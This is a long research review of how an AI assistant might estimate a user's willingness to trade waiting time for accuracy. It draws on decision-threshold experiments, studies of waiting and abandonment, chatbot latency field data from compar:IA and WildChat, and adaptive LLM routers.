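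Studies have found conflicting effects of difficulty on the threshold. In *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination*, Deakin, Schofield and Heinke (2024) found higher thresholds on harder questions about moving or colored dots, and noted that most studies had not. In *Incentive motivation improves numerosity discrimination*, thresholds were higher on the easier comparisons.

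When easy and hard questions come in a random order, a person can't choose a threshold for each one, because they don't know how hard a question is until they start answering it. An apparent effect of difficulty may instead come from a threshold that changes during the decision. A threshold that falls with time will look lower on hard questions, which take longer, and one that rises will look higher. An assistant should probably not correct the threshold for difficulty until the experiments agree on the direction of the effect.

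### Does time pressure change only the threshold?

Hedge and colleagues made the usual assumption, which psychologists call *selective influence*, that an instruction to hurry changes a person's threshold and no other part of the model. The assumption is convenient because it lets a researcher estimate one drift rate and one non-decision time for each person and attribute every effect of the instruction to caution. If it is false, some of the apparent change in caution is a change in another parameter, such as drift rate.

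There is good evidence that emphasizing speed often changes more than the threshold. In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) asked people to judge brightness and found that an emphasis on speed lowered both the amount and the quality of the evidence they gathered. The result held in a word task and a memory task, and with two different models. According to Deakin and colleagues, a later reanalysis found that non-decision time had fallen too.

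An assistant can misjudge a person's preferences by a large margin if it assumes that their drift rate stays the same when they hurry. Suppose a person's drift rate is 1 when they take their time and 0.8 when they hurry, and their threshold when they hurry is 1.0. They will be right 69% of the time when they hurry. An assistant that assumed a drift rate of 1 would infer a threshold of 0.8 from that accuracy, and would conclude that the person considers an error as bad as losing 1.7 seconds, when the correct figure is 2.6 seconds.

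A more demanding test uses several degrees of time pressure. For *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people each make 5,000 decisions about which way a briefly shown pattern tilted. Five settings penalized response time differently, from no penalty to one so severe that most people responded so fast they were close to guessing. The main analysis excluded five people who never got that fast, but including them made little difference.

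With no penalty, errors were 51 milliseconds slower than correct answers, but under the second most severe penalty they were 38 milliseconds faster. Under the most severe penalty, the two differed by only 13 milliseconds, since errors and correct answers can hardly differ in speed when people are nearly guessing. The response time for errors minus that for correct answers therefore forms a U when plotted against time pressure. The spread of response times relative to their average also formed a U, as did how far their distribution stretched toward slow responses.

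The diffusion model could not reproduce any of these patterns when only the threshold changed with time pressure. In one common version, where the variation in starting points grows in proportion to the threshold, changing the threshold can widen or narrow the gap between errors and correct answers but can't reverse it. Another version can reverse it, but only if evidence sometimes starts beyond the boundary, which makes little sense. When Rafiei and Rahnev let every parameter change, time pressure had a slightly larger standardized effect on drift rate (2.89) than on the threshold (2.45), and the fit was still imperfect.

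### Evidence that arrives gradually

One explanation is that the standard model wrongly assumes that useful evidence arrives at a constant average rate as soon as it starts. Smith and Lilburn argue that people take about 400 milliseconds to form a full impression of which way a cloud of dots is moving, so early evidence is weaker than late evidence. If its strength rises steadily from zero to full over 400 milliseconds, somebody who decides after 200 milliseconds has used evidence at a quarter of full strength on average, and somebody who decides after 800 has used it at three quarters. Fitting the standard model would then give the faster person a lower drift rate, though both see equally well.

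Smith and Lilburn were responding to a project by Gilles Dutilh and colleagues, in which 17 teams of modelers received pairs of data sets and had to say what differed between the two conditions. The teams generally identified changes in caution correctly, but they often also reported a change in non-decision time that the experimenters had not meant to cause. Smith and Lilburn refitted the full data from all 20 participants with a model in which evidence grows over time. This model fitted much better, and the difference in non-decision time between speed and accuracy instructions shrank from 16 milliseconds to 3 and was no longer significant.

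Drift rates were 14% to 16% higher under accuracy instructions in the standard model and still 9% to 10% higher in the new one, although Smith and Lilburn had expected the difference to disappear. They suggest that people who hurry also attend less closely. Adding this effect to the model improved the fit for most participants, but drift rates were still 10% to 12% higher under accuracy instructions. Deakin and colleagues later found support for gradual evidence in both motion and color judgments. Even so, when Smith compared simpler models in 2023, he let non-decision time vary with instructions because the models fitted substantially better that way.

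Time pressure doesn't always affect the drift rate. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* (Thomas, Scerif and colleagues, 2026), 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic children aged 6 to 14 judged moving dots twice, once with instructions to be fast and once with instructions to be accurate. There was overwhelming evidence that both thresholds and non-decision times changed, though the comparison of how far the two groups adjusted their thresholds was inconclusive. The data were about 14 times more likely if the instructions had no effect on drift rate. The best-fitting model in *Are you confident enough to act?* likewise had one drift rate for both instructions but separate thresholds and non-decision times.

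| Experiment | Source of time pressure | Threshold | Drift rate | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rae and colleagues | Instructions | Lower | Lower | Shorter in a later reanalysis |
| Zhang and Rowe, early in training | Instructions and deadline | Lower | Lower | Shorter |
| Zhang and Rowe, after training | Instructions and deadline | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rafiei and Rahnev | Penalty on time | Lower | Lower | Shorter |
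| Thomas and colleagues | Instructions and points | Lower | No change | Shorter |
| Wolf and Lappe | Reward that shrinks with time | Lower | Higher | Shorter |

Zhang and Rowe's results suggest that selective influence might hold once people have practiced, but the study had only six participants. Lack of practice also can't fully explain why drift rates fall, because the children's drift rates did not fall even though they had little practice. Only the threshold moved the same way every time. An assistant can reasonably expect a hurried user to have a lower threshold, but to measure how much lower, it should estimate drift rate and non-decision time separately for hurried and unhurried decisions.

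### Separating the person from the situation

A simple way to put these findings together is to write each measured threshold as a sum:

threshold = overall average + person + situation + person-by-situation + noise

The person term is how much more cautious someone is than other people across situations, and the situation term is how much a situation changes everyone's caution. The person-by-situation term covers cases such as a student who is careful only when asked to be. Noise includes measurement error and day-to-day changes. A sum suits these data better than a product because the average threshold was more than twice as high under accuracy instructions as under speed instructions, but the differences between students were only slightly larger.

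The results from Hedge and colleagues give a rough idea of how large each term is. Treat speed and accuracy as two equally common situations. In the flanker task, half the gap between the two averages is 19.4, so the situation contributes a variance of 19.4², or 376. Differences between students under the same instruction contribute another 211. Almost none of that is the person term, because thresholds under the two instructions were unrelated. The reliability of the adjustments, 0.50, suggests that about half of the 211 is a lasting person-by-situation effect and half is noise. In the Stroop task, students' thresholds under the two instructions were weakly related. A little over half of what they shared lasted until the second session and counts as the person term, and the rest is noise. The table gives the shares for both tasks:

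| Term | Flanker | Stroop |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 64% | 66% |
| Person | 0% | 7% |
| Person-by-situation | 18% | 9% |
| Noise | 18% | 18% |

The person's share would be larger in a group more varied than psychology students, and larger still if the situations were less extreme. If the two Stroop averages were a third as far apart, the situation's share would fall to 18% and the person's would rise to about 16%. Knowing the user would be more useful than these shares suggest for an assistant whose users mostly ask the same kind of question in the same kind of mood.

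Even so, the situation is the first thing to find out. Here is how far off a forecast of someone's Stroop threshold would typically be, depending on what the assistant knew:

| What the assistant knows | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Only the overall average | 24.5 |
| The person's general caution, but not the situation | 23.7 |
| The situation, but nothing about the person | 14.2 |
| The situation, and the person's threshold in the other situation that day | 13.4 |
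| The situation, and the person's threshold in the same situation four weeks ago | 12.7 |

Knowing the situation removes about 40% of the error. Adding data from hundreds of the person's decisions then removes only 6% to 11% of the remaining error.

The situation term is also the easiest to estimate, because the assistant can use data from all users. If a thousand users each provide one Stroop threshold in a given situation, their average has a standard error of about 0.45, while the gap between the two situations is 40. The assistant can apply this estimate to a new user as soon as it recognizes the situation, for example from the kind of task, the consequences of a wrong answer, or a stated deadline. A message such as "quick question before my meeting" is roughly equivalent to the speed instruction.

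The person term takes much longer to estimate. In the Stroop data, about 46% of the variance between students under the same instruction lasted until the second session, but only about 19% both lasted and carried over to the other instruction. So when the assistant uses one measurement of a user's threshold to predict their caution in a different situation, it should give the measurement's deviation from the situation's average a weight of only 0.19. After measurements on four days, each in a different situation, the weight rises to 0.48, and after ten days to 0.70. In the flanker data, the weight would stay close to zero.

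The assistant can learn a person-by-situation term sooner if the situation recurs. When it predicts a user's caution in the same situation that all its measurements came from, the weight is 0.46 after one day and 0.77 after four. These weights assume hundreds of decisions a day and would be lower with fewer. A separate estimate for quizzes is therefore worth keeping for a student who takes a vocabulary quiz every evening. When she first asks for help with a rental contract, the assistant should start from how cautious people generally are about contracts and adjust only slightly for her behavior on quizzes.

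## What waiting, follow-ups and abandonment reveal

Thresholds describe people's own decisions, and no published study appears to have tested whether people with higher thresholds also wait longer for a machine.

In the nearest evidence, Hedge and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between thresholds and self-reported impulsivity. They also note that psychologists often separate impulsive action, such as failing to hold back a quick response, from impulsive choice, such as failing to wait for a larger reward. Thresholds usually come from the quick tasks that researchers use to study impulsive action, while waiting for an assistant looks more like a matter of choice. This is a reason to expect a weak link between thresholds and waiting, but nobody seems to have measured it.

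For now, an assistant has to learn about a user's patience from how they behave while they wait and after an answer arrives.

### How leaving limits the possible values

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a user who sends a request, waits for the answer and, if it fails, either tries again or gives up. Each attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p. Success is worth V seconds of waiting to the user.

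A single attempt has a net value of Vp − t. If p stays the same, a user who keeps trying until the assistant succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, which take t/p seconds. Persisting is therefore worth V − t/p, which is positive whenever Vp is greater than t. A failure changes none of these values in this model, so a user who was right to start is right to continue until the assistant succeeds.

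Suppose someone sits through 20-second attempts that work half the time. Success must be worth more than 40 seconds to them. If they leave when attempts take 60 seconds, it must be worth less than 120. But these limits depend on how often the user expects an attempt to work:

| Expected chance of success | V is above | V is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 s | 75 s |
| 50% | 40 s | 120 s |
| 20% | 100 s | 300 s |

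The upper limit is always three times the lower one because 60 seconds is three times 20. If the assistant also saw the user stay for 30-second attempts and leave when they took 45, the upper limit would be only one and a half times the lower one. However, observing the user's response to more delays can't show which row of the table is correct. As Mahmood points out, users generally don't know the true chance of success and have to act on what they believe. A user who leaves may not care much about the answer, or may care a great deal and expect the assistant to fail.

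Users' beliefs also change with experience. Say a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant can handle a task, in which case each attempt works 80% of the time. They therefore give the first attempt a 40% chance of working. After one failure, they should think it much more likely that the task is beyond the assistant, and give the next attempt only a 13% chance. If success is worth 120 seconds to them and each attempt takes 20, they should try once and then leave. An assistant that assumed a constant 40% would infer from the first attempt that V is above 50 seconds, and from the departure that it is below 50. This contradiction is a useful sign that the user has changed their mind about the assistant. The correct probabilities put V between 50 and 150 seconds.

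Whether a user stays also depends on what they expect the assistant to do next. Suppose a fast model takes 10 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time, a stronger one takes 16 seconds and succeeds 50% of the time, and the user considers success worth 40 seconds of waiting. The fast model alone isn't worth the wait. According to Mahmood's formula, a user whose first attempt has failed should stay only if they see at least a 20% chance that the assistant will switch to the stronger model. A user who doesn't know the stronger model exists will leave, and will seem less patient than they are.

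V can also be much lower than the amount of time the user would give up to avoid an error. If they could find the right answer in 30 seconds with a search engine, another attempt with the assistant saves them 30 seconds when it works and takes t seconds either way. They should try again only if 30p is greater than t, so V is 30 seconds even if acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour of their time. Leaving therefore shows how much the assistant's help is worth compared with the user's next best option, but not how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

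### People learn how long to wait

Users also have beliefs about when an answer will arrive. McGuire and Kable (2011) tested how much these beliefs matter in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*. They gave 40 people in a shopping mall ten minutes to earn money by waiting. Each wait paid 15 cents if the person stayed to the end, but people could give up at any time, take 1 cent and start a new wait.

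For half the participants, delays were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds, so the longer they had waited, the sooner they could expect the reward. Their best policy was never to give up. For the others, half the delays were under 3.6 seconds, but a quarter were longer than 15.9 seconds and some lasted up to 90. After waiting 3.6 seconds, someone in this group had a 50% chance of waiting at least another 12, so participants in this group earned the most by giving up after a few seconds.

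Nobody told the participants about the delays, but they learned quickly, and the groups began to differ within about a minute. Over the first 11 seconds of a delay, the median participant was willing to wait 9.7 seconds in the first group and 3.3 in the second. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* reports that people learned in the same way in a later experiment, and that stress did not change how long they waited.

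The same user might wait patiently for an assistant that always answers within 12 seconds but quickly abandon one that sometimes hangs. Comparing the user's behavior with each assistant would show a large difference in patience, even though the user's preferences hadn't changed.

People's patience also depends on what else they could do with the time. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) had 50 fasting participants do a similar task. Participants gave up sooner when the delays allowed them to earn money faster. A second is worth more to a person who could spend it earning more, so this is a real change in their speed-accuracy preference. But the change comes from the situation, so an assistant shouldn't store it as a trait.

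Researchers have studied the same problem in call centers for longer. *Structural estimation of callers' delay sensitivity in call centers* (Akşin, Ata and colleagues, 2013) models each caller to an Israeli call center as repeatedly deciding whether to hang up, based on how much they dislike waiting longer and how much they value being served. Mahmood's inequality gives a simple version of the rule. If an answer is worth 60 seconds of waiting and the user reconsiders every 10 seconds, they should stay while the chance that it will arrive in the next 10 seconds is above about one in six, and leave if it drops below that.

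Akşin and colleagues modeled callers as differing in how much they dislike waiting and how much they value being served. They warn that a model in which hang-up behavior stays fixed can mislead a call center planning a major change, because callers will adapt to the new waits. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* reports that delay announcements also affect when callers hang up. Showing an assistant's users a reliable estimate of the remaining time would change their behavior too, but it would give better evidence of how long they expected to wait.

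### How to measure one person's patience

We learn more about a user's patience when they quit than when they get an answer. If they give up after 12 seconds, that was their limit on that occasion. If the answer arrives after 4 seconds, we know only that they would have waited at least 4. Researchers combine both kinds of evidence in a survival curve, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

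For example, suppose a user waits for ten answers. Five arrive, after 2, 4, 4, 9 and 15 seconds, and the user gives up on the others after 6, 12, 12, 20 and 20 seconds. At 6 seconds, seven waits are still in progress and the user abandons one, so the estimated chance of waiting longer than 6 seconds is 6/7. At 12 seconds, five are still in progress and the user abandons two, so the estimated chance of waiting longer than 12 seconds is 6/7 × 3/5, or 51%. Counting three quits in ten requests would give 70%, but four of those answers arrived before 12 seconds, so they don't show whether the user would have waited that long.

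Chen, Fulford and McGuire (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence*, used this method to find out whether patience is stable. They tested 141 people online twice, three weeks apart. In each session, participants spent ten minutes in a setting where the best strategy was to give up after 2.3 seconds and ten minutes in one where the best strategy was always to wait. They had to keep pressing a key to continue waiting.

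The median participant was willing to wait 5.9 of the first 12 seconds of a delay in the first setting and 7.5 in the second, so people adjusted, but far less than they should have. Their willingness to wait correlated between sessions at 0.57 in the first setting and 0.74 in the second. The difference between a person's two scores, which measures how well they adapt, was less stable, correlating between sessions at 0.49.

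The researchers also fitted a learning model to explain each person's behavior, and its parameters were even less stable. The parameter for how steeply people discounted later rewards, which seems closest to patience, correlated at only 0.19. An assistant would probably do better to store how many seconds a person usually waits in a given setting than a fitted trait meant to explain those waits.

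These results also suggest that the missing study of thresholds and waiting would be practical to run. If the true correlation were 0.3 and both measures had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.21, and a study of about 180 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Why hard questions hide the effect of waiting

A real assistant's delays depend partly on the question. Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and reasoning models are both slower and stronger. If people ask more follow-ups about hard questions, slow answers will seem to encourage follow-ups even if the waiting itself puts people off. To isolate the effect of waiting, researchers need delays that vary for reasons unrelated to the question.

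Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found such delays at compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and compare the answers. Model providers were busier on some days than others, and a flaw in the website's server made every visitor wait while one model was slow to respond.

The researchers first calculated how much longer each answer took than usual for that model and amount of text. They then measured congestion as the average slowness of the same model's answers to other visitors that day. A model that is unusually slow for everyone else will probably be slow for you too, and your question can't be the reason. They compared models on the same day so that a day with unusual visitors wouldn't distort the results.

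The data covered 324,029 conversations from 134,071 identified visitors. After the first pair of answers, 23% of visitors asked a second question. Each doubling of the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. That estimate uses all the variation in slowness, some of which might still come from the questions. Using only the variation caused by congestion gives 1.4 points, which is the cleanest estimate but fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.7. Congested models also wrote slightly less reasoning text, which might have made their answers a little worse.

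Most of the loss came from the longest waits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng divided conversations into ten equal groups, from fastest to slowest. Visitors were about equally likely to continue in the eight fastest groups, where median waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. The share who continued was 0.9 percentage points lower in the next group, where the median wait was 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, where it was 111 seconds. A constant penalty per second would not describe these visitors well, because they seem to have minded only the long waits.

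The researchers also tested this in everyday use with WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. Across 4.4 million replies between April 2023 and July 2025, slower replies again made users less likely to send another message. When a reply took roughly 2.7 times as long, the chance of another message fell by 1.3 percentage points from an average of 39%, or by 1.8 points when only congestion caused the delay.

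Replies in this replication were much faster than on compar:IA, with a median of 6 seconds, and most of the fall in further messages came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The congestion result came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models and from later replies in a conversation. For newer models, the estimate was slightly positive and too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction. The studies agree that waiting tends to discourage further messages, but differ on how long a wait it takes.

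A lost follow-up is also ambiguous. In Mahmood's model, a provider may take a follow-up as a sign that the previous answer failed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat a follow-up as a decision to keep using the service, while noting that people may stop because they have what they need. Both readings are plausible, so an assistant that tried to maximize follow-ups could reward incomplete answers.

### Answers that appear too fast

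Visitors to compar:IA could also vote for the better of two answers. Among answers that visitors watched being written, extra time made no detectable difference to the vote. The change in an answer's chance of winning when the wait doubled was between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Visitors may still have minded waiting, because a vote compares two answers and can't reflect a delay that affects both.

Answers that appeared all at once did much worse. In March 2026, the website began storing answers to save money. When a visitor's opening question matched one that the same model had recently answered, the website chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually, like new answers, but the server cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

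For the same question, replaying an answer all at once, instead of letting visitors watch it being written, lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties. Differences in the text didn't cause this drop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 265 answers that had won or lost votes in both forms, and these won 57% of the time when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once.

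Replayed answers may get fewer thumbs-up partly because of the contrast with an answer still being written next to them. When both answers were replays, they still got fewer thumbs-up than new answers, but the drop was about half as large (1.4 points instead of 3.0). Most of the questions were also simple and had been asked by many people, such as the capital of France. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers.

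The better explanation for these votes is that people like to watch an answer unfold, either because it looks like more work went into it or because it is easier to read. The experiment can't distinguish between these two reasons, but it does suggest an easy remedy, which is to display a stored answer at a comfortable reading pace. An assistant that learned only from these votes might miss this explanation and conclude that people like to wait.

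### A laboratory test with fixed delays

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, which then appeared at a fixed speed. Each person completed three tasks with the help of an LLM assistant, either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as improving a reply to a friend.

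In the study mentioned earlier, participants who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful. But the delay had no detectable effect on what they did. They copied, pasted and restarted conversations about equally often at every delay. The number of requests they sent varied with the task instead, averaging 6.2 when they were creating something and 5.1 when they were giving advice.

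This seems to contradict the results from compar:IA, but the experiment gave people little reason or opportunity to act on impatience. They were paid to finish all three tasks, and the interface disabled the buttons for sending, editing and regenerating while they waited. People made between five and six requests each, so the longest delay added only about 100 seconds to a session that typically took 25 minutes. The experiment also had only about 80 people per delay, so it would often have missed a change of less than a fifth in the number of requests.

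Another difference is that the laboratory experiment varied the time to the first word, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the time to the full answer. In the experiment, a 300-token answer took another 12 seconds to appear after the first word, so the full waits would have been about 14, 21 and 32 seconds. On compar:IA, waits in that range made almost no difference to follow-ups either. The findings about behavior may therefore be compatible, at least for those two groups.

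The findings about quality are harder to compare, because users may interpret a delay before the first word as thinking but see slow writing as merely slow. In the experiment, 31% of those who noticed a delay and commented on it took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, and this was more common with longer delays. A few worried that their connection had failed.

### What it would take to estimate one user

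All these results are averages. A fall of 1.3 points could mean that every visitor was slightly less likely to continue, or that one in ten was 13 points less likely and the rest were unaffected. We can't determine which from the compar:IA data, because they contain fewer than three conversations per identified visitor. In the laboratory, each person experienced only one delay, so we don't know how the same person would have reacted to another.

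Follow-ups are also too weak a signal to measure one person's sensitivity to waiting. Suppose an assistant doubled the wait in a random half of a user's conversations. It would need about 32,000 conversations, or nearly nine years at ten a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average-sized effect. It would still need about 1,200 for a user five times as sensitive as average.

Quits during a wait are much more informative, because each one shows how many seconds the user waited before giving up. If a user's limit varies by about 50% from one occasion to the next, twenty quits would determine their typical limit to within about 11%. If they abandon one request in ten, collecting twenty quits would take 200 requests. But if the user expects a success rate of 20% and the estimate assumes they expect 50%, the estimate of V would still be wrong by a factor of 2.5. After the first few dozen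 quits, finding out what the user expects would be more useful than observing more quits.

The delays need to vary for reasons unrelated to the question, and widely enough that the user sometimes stays and sometimes leaves. Natural congestion isn't enough, since a typical difference in congestion on compar:IA changed waiting times by only about 10%. An assistant could add random delays, but these would waste the user's time and could mislead them, since people may mistake a pause for careful thought. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* recommends being open with users about any delay designed to influence how they see an answer.

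A more useful experiment would vary the effort level at random when the assistant is unsure which one is best, and display the expected wait. The user would then get more effort in return for a longer wait. The assistant would need to keep separate estimates for different kinds of task. It would also need to record whether the user left before the first word, during the answer or after it, because someone who leaves halfway through may already have found what they wanted.

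### Message timing, retries and "quick question"

The time between an answer and the user's next message is a poor measure of patience, partly because it depends on how fast the assistant was. In WildChat, when a reply took about 2.7 times as long, users who continued took about 19% longer to send their next request, perhaps because they had switched to something else while they waited. An assistant that mistook this effect of its own slowness for a sign of a careful, patient user might slow down further.

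A retry is more useful because it sets a lower limit. Someone who asks for another attempt after a bad answer presumably thinks it is worth the wait, so Vp must be greater than t. But retries can be rare. In the laboratory experiment, only 16 of the 240 participants ever regenerated an answer and 13 edited an earlier request. Most wrote a new message, which might be a correction, a new idea or the next step in the task.

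Impatient users may also write fewer and longer messages. Twelve participants said the delays changed how they used the assistant, and seven of them were in the 20-second group. One put as much information as possible into each request to avoid sending another. A long, detailed request could therefore come from a person who wants a thorough answer or from one who wants to wait only once. In both cases, the assistant should try hard to get the answer right the first time.

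Words such as "quick question" describe the situation more directly, but they are ambiguous too. The user may be in a hurry, may think the question is easy, or may just be polite. Suppose that users are in a hurry for 20% of their requests, and that the phrase appears in 6% of hurried requests and 2% of the rest. Seeing the phrase would then raise the chance that the user is in a hurry to 43%. That might justify starting with a short answer and offering to check it, but not skipping the check when a mistake would be serious. "I need this in two minutes" is much clearer, because it sets a deadline and the assistant can use the full two minutes.

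## Learning the trade-off from choices, ratings and settings

When a user leaves after 20 seconds, the assistant has to guess how good an answer they expected. It can avoid most of this guessing by offering a choice between a quick answer and a slower, more reliable one, and saying roughly how long each takes and how often each is right. If the user believes those figures, their choice is direct evidence of how they weigh errors against waiting.

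### Choosing between a quick answer and a slow one

Suppose the slow answer takes 20 seconds longer and is right 10 percentage points more often. Choosing it means waiting an average of 200 seconds for each error avoided. If a user chooses it, then w/c, the longest wait the user would accept to avoid one error, is above 200 seconds. If the same user won't wait 20 seconds for a gain of 2 points, w/c is below 1,000 seconds.

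People aren't perfectly consistent, so a model of these choices should predict probabilities. The simplest one uses a logistic function:

P(slow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × accuracy gain − c × added delay)))

The user is equally likely to choose either answer when the gain in accuracy exactly offsets the delay. If w = 50 and c = 0.1, the ratio w/c is 500 seconds, and the user accepts the 10-point offer 95% of the time. They also accept the 2-point offer 27% of the time, although the gain is too small to justify the delay for them. Doubling both w and c would leave the ratio unchanged but move these acceptance rates to 99.8% and 12%. The ratio therefore determines how long a delay the user considers worthwhile for a given gain, and the sizes of w and c determine how consistently they choose accordingly.

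Logistic regression finds the w and c that make a user's choices most likely, but it works only if the offers vary. If the slow answer always adds 20 seconds and 10 points, the method can estimate only 0.1w − 20c, which has the same value for infinitely many pairs of w and c.

### What other users' choices add

After two choices, the assistant knows little more than that the price is probably between 200 and 1,000 seconds. It can narrow this range with a *prior*, which describes how common each price is among other users. Suppose there are four kinds of user, all with c = 0.1. The table shows how likely each price is for a user who accepted the 10-point offer and refused the 2-point one.

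| Price of an error | Share of other users | Likelihood from the two choices alone | Likelihood with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 30% | 16% | 17% |
| 300 s | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| 900 s | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| 2,700 s | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The choices nearly rule out a trade-off value of 2,700 seconds but hardly distinguish 300 from 900. The prior makes 300 about twice as likely as 900 because it is more common among users. A value of 100 seconds is still possible, since a user with that value would accept the 10-point offer about a quarter of the time.

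To tell whether the user would wait up to 300 or 900 seconds to avoid one error, the assistant could next offer a 10-point gain in accuracy for 60 extra seconds, or 600 seconds per error avoided. The chance that the user's limit is 900 rises from 26% to 88% if they accept and falls to 2% if they refuse. An offer of 2 points for 12 seconds has the same rate, but it would move the chance only to 40% or 16%, because so little is at stake that the user might choose either answer. A good comparison therefore has a rate between the limits the assistant is unsure about and two answers that differ enough for the user to care.

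For a user this consistent, sixteen offers of a 10-point gain in accuracy would be enough to estimate the longest wait they would accept for it, with a standard error of about 50 seconds, if the waits offered were close to that limit. Collecting twenty abandoned waits might take far more requests, around 200.

But a more precise estimate of how long the user would wait to avoid an error is useful only if it could change which answer the assistant gives. With the quick, medium and slow answers from the first table, the best answer changes only at 170 and 2,000 seconds per error, so the assistant has no reason to tell 300 from 900. It would do better to offer the user a trade at about 170 seconds per error, which would help show whether the user would wait 100 seconds or 300.

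### Routers that adapt to a user

Researchers have built routers that learn about individual users in similar ways, though with money in place of waiting. MetaRouter, which Zeng, Tang and Ding (2026), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning*, introduce, learns from comparisons between two models' answers:

1. The researchers simulate users who score each answer as w × quality − (1 − w) × price. Each user has a different w.
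2. Each simulated user compares two answers to the same request and picks the one with the higher score.
3. A neural network turns each comparison into a short list of numbers. The router averages these lists into one vector that represents the user.
4. Another network combines this vector with a new request and picks a model.
5. Training adjusts both networks together, so that the router picks models whose answers score well for each simulated user.

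After training, the networks stay fixed, and about six comparisons from a new user were enough for good performance. With more comparisons, the router's picks matched the best possible ones more often, leveling off at about 86% after 18 comparisons. On a measure that combines quality and cost across users, MetaRouter scored 0.84 on one dataset, compared with 0.78 for the best rival and 0.92 for a perfect router. Its lead was smaller on unfamiliar questions, and on one set of hard mathematics problems a rival beat it on two of three measures.

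Real people would probably need more than six comparisons, because they sometimes misjudge an answer or change their minds. The vector also has no units, so it doesn't show how many seconds or cents a user would give up to avoid an error. The router seems to work despite some changes of model, since it still outperformed competing methods when the researchers replaced both models without retraining the router.

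Wei and colleagues' router must be given the trade-off, but it can learn from the feedback available to a deployed assistant, which covers only the model it chose. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the gambler who learns only about the slot machines they play. For each training request, the router receives random weights for quality and cost, picks a model, and observes that model's quality and cost. If the weighted result is better than the batch average, the router becomes more likely to make the same pick in similar cases. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps it trying different models.

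On five familiar kinds of task, this router averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model. On three new kinds, it scored 66.1%, compared with 64.5%. Over all eight, it cost about a seventh as much as the largest model. These tests used benchmark records of each model's quality and cost in dollars, and involved no users.

An assistant could use the same design for waiting time, with some changes. The router divides each cost by a cap and treats all costs above the cap as equal. With a cap of 120 seconds, a ten-minute wait would count the same as a two-minute one. A weight of about 0.45 on quality would represent a user willing to wait 100 seconds per error avoided, and a weight of about 0.97 would represent one willing to wait 3,600. Because training draws the weights evenly between 0 and 1, only about 3% of the training examples would represent users willing to wait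 longer than that.

### Keeping a user satisfied

Another approach is to set a minimum share of answers that should satisfy the user and meet that target as cheaply as possible. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) aims to meet the target with high probability. After each answer, the user says whether it was good enough, and the router uses this feedback to estimate how likely each model is to satisfy this user on each kind of request. It adds a margin to the most uncertain estimates so that it tries models it has little data on.

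The router also keeps a running satisfaction deficit, which starts at zero and can't go below it. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

cost − deficit × estimated chance of satisfaction

Suppose the target is 80% over 100 requests. With the settings from the paper's experiments, an unsatisfactory answer adds 0.475 to the deficit and a satisfactory one subtracts 0.025. Suppose also that a cheap model costs 0.1 and satisfies the user 70% of the time, while a strong one costs 0.5 and satisfies them 95% of the time. The strong model is the better choice once the deficit exceeds 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. Four unsatisfactory answers in a row would raise the deficit from 0 to 1.9, and the router would then use the strong model for about the next 12 requests if all of its answers were satisfactory.

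The deficit is how much the router will spend to get one more satisfactory answer. The router sets this amount from the target and its recent results, without measuring what the user would give up for that answer. It would therefore treat a patient user and an impatient one the same if they liked the same answers.

In simulations of 1,000 requests, the router met its 80% target in about 95% of runs, as intended. It almost never met the target without the deficit, or without a small safety margin above the target. The router cost less when it learned about three simulated users separately than when it pooled their feedback. Anjarlekar and colleagues also tried it on 100 requests with five real language models, but a formula generated the users' replies from another model's ratings of the answers.

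They proved that the router will meet its target over a long enough series of requests if it can fall back on a model known to satisfy the user more often than the target requires. But in the experiments they shrank the margin for uncertainty to 0.5% of its size in the proof, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. Like the other two papers, theirs counts the cost of running the models but not users' waiting time, and includes no real users.

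### Comparing finished answers hides the wait

Replacing the price with a delay isn't enough to adapt MetaRouter to waiting. Its users compare two finished answers, which works for money because the screen can show each answer's price. But by the time both answers are finished, the user has already waited for the slower one. Picking the faster answer saves them no time, so their choice should depend only on which answer is better.

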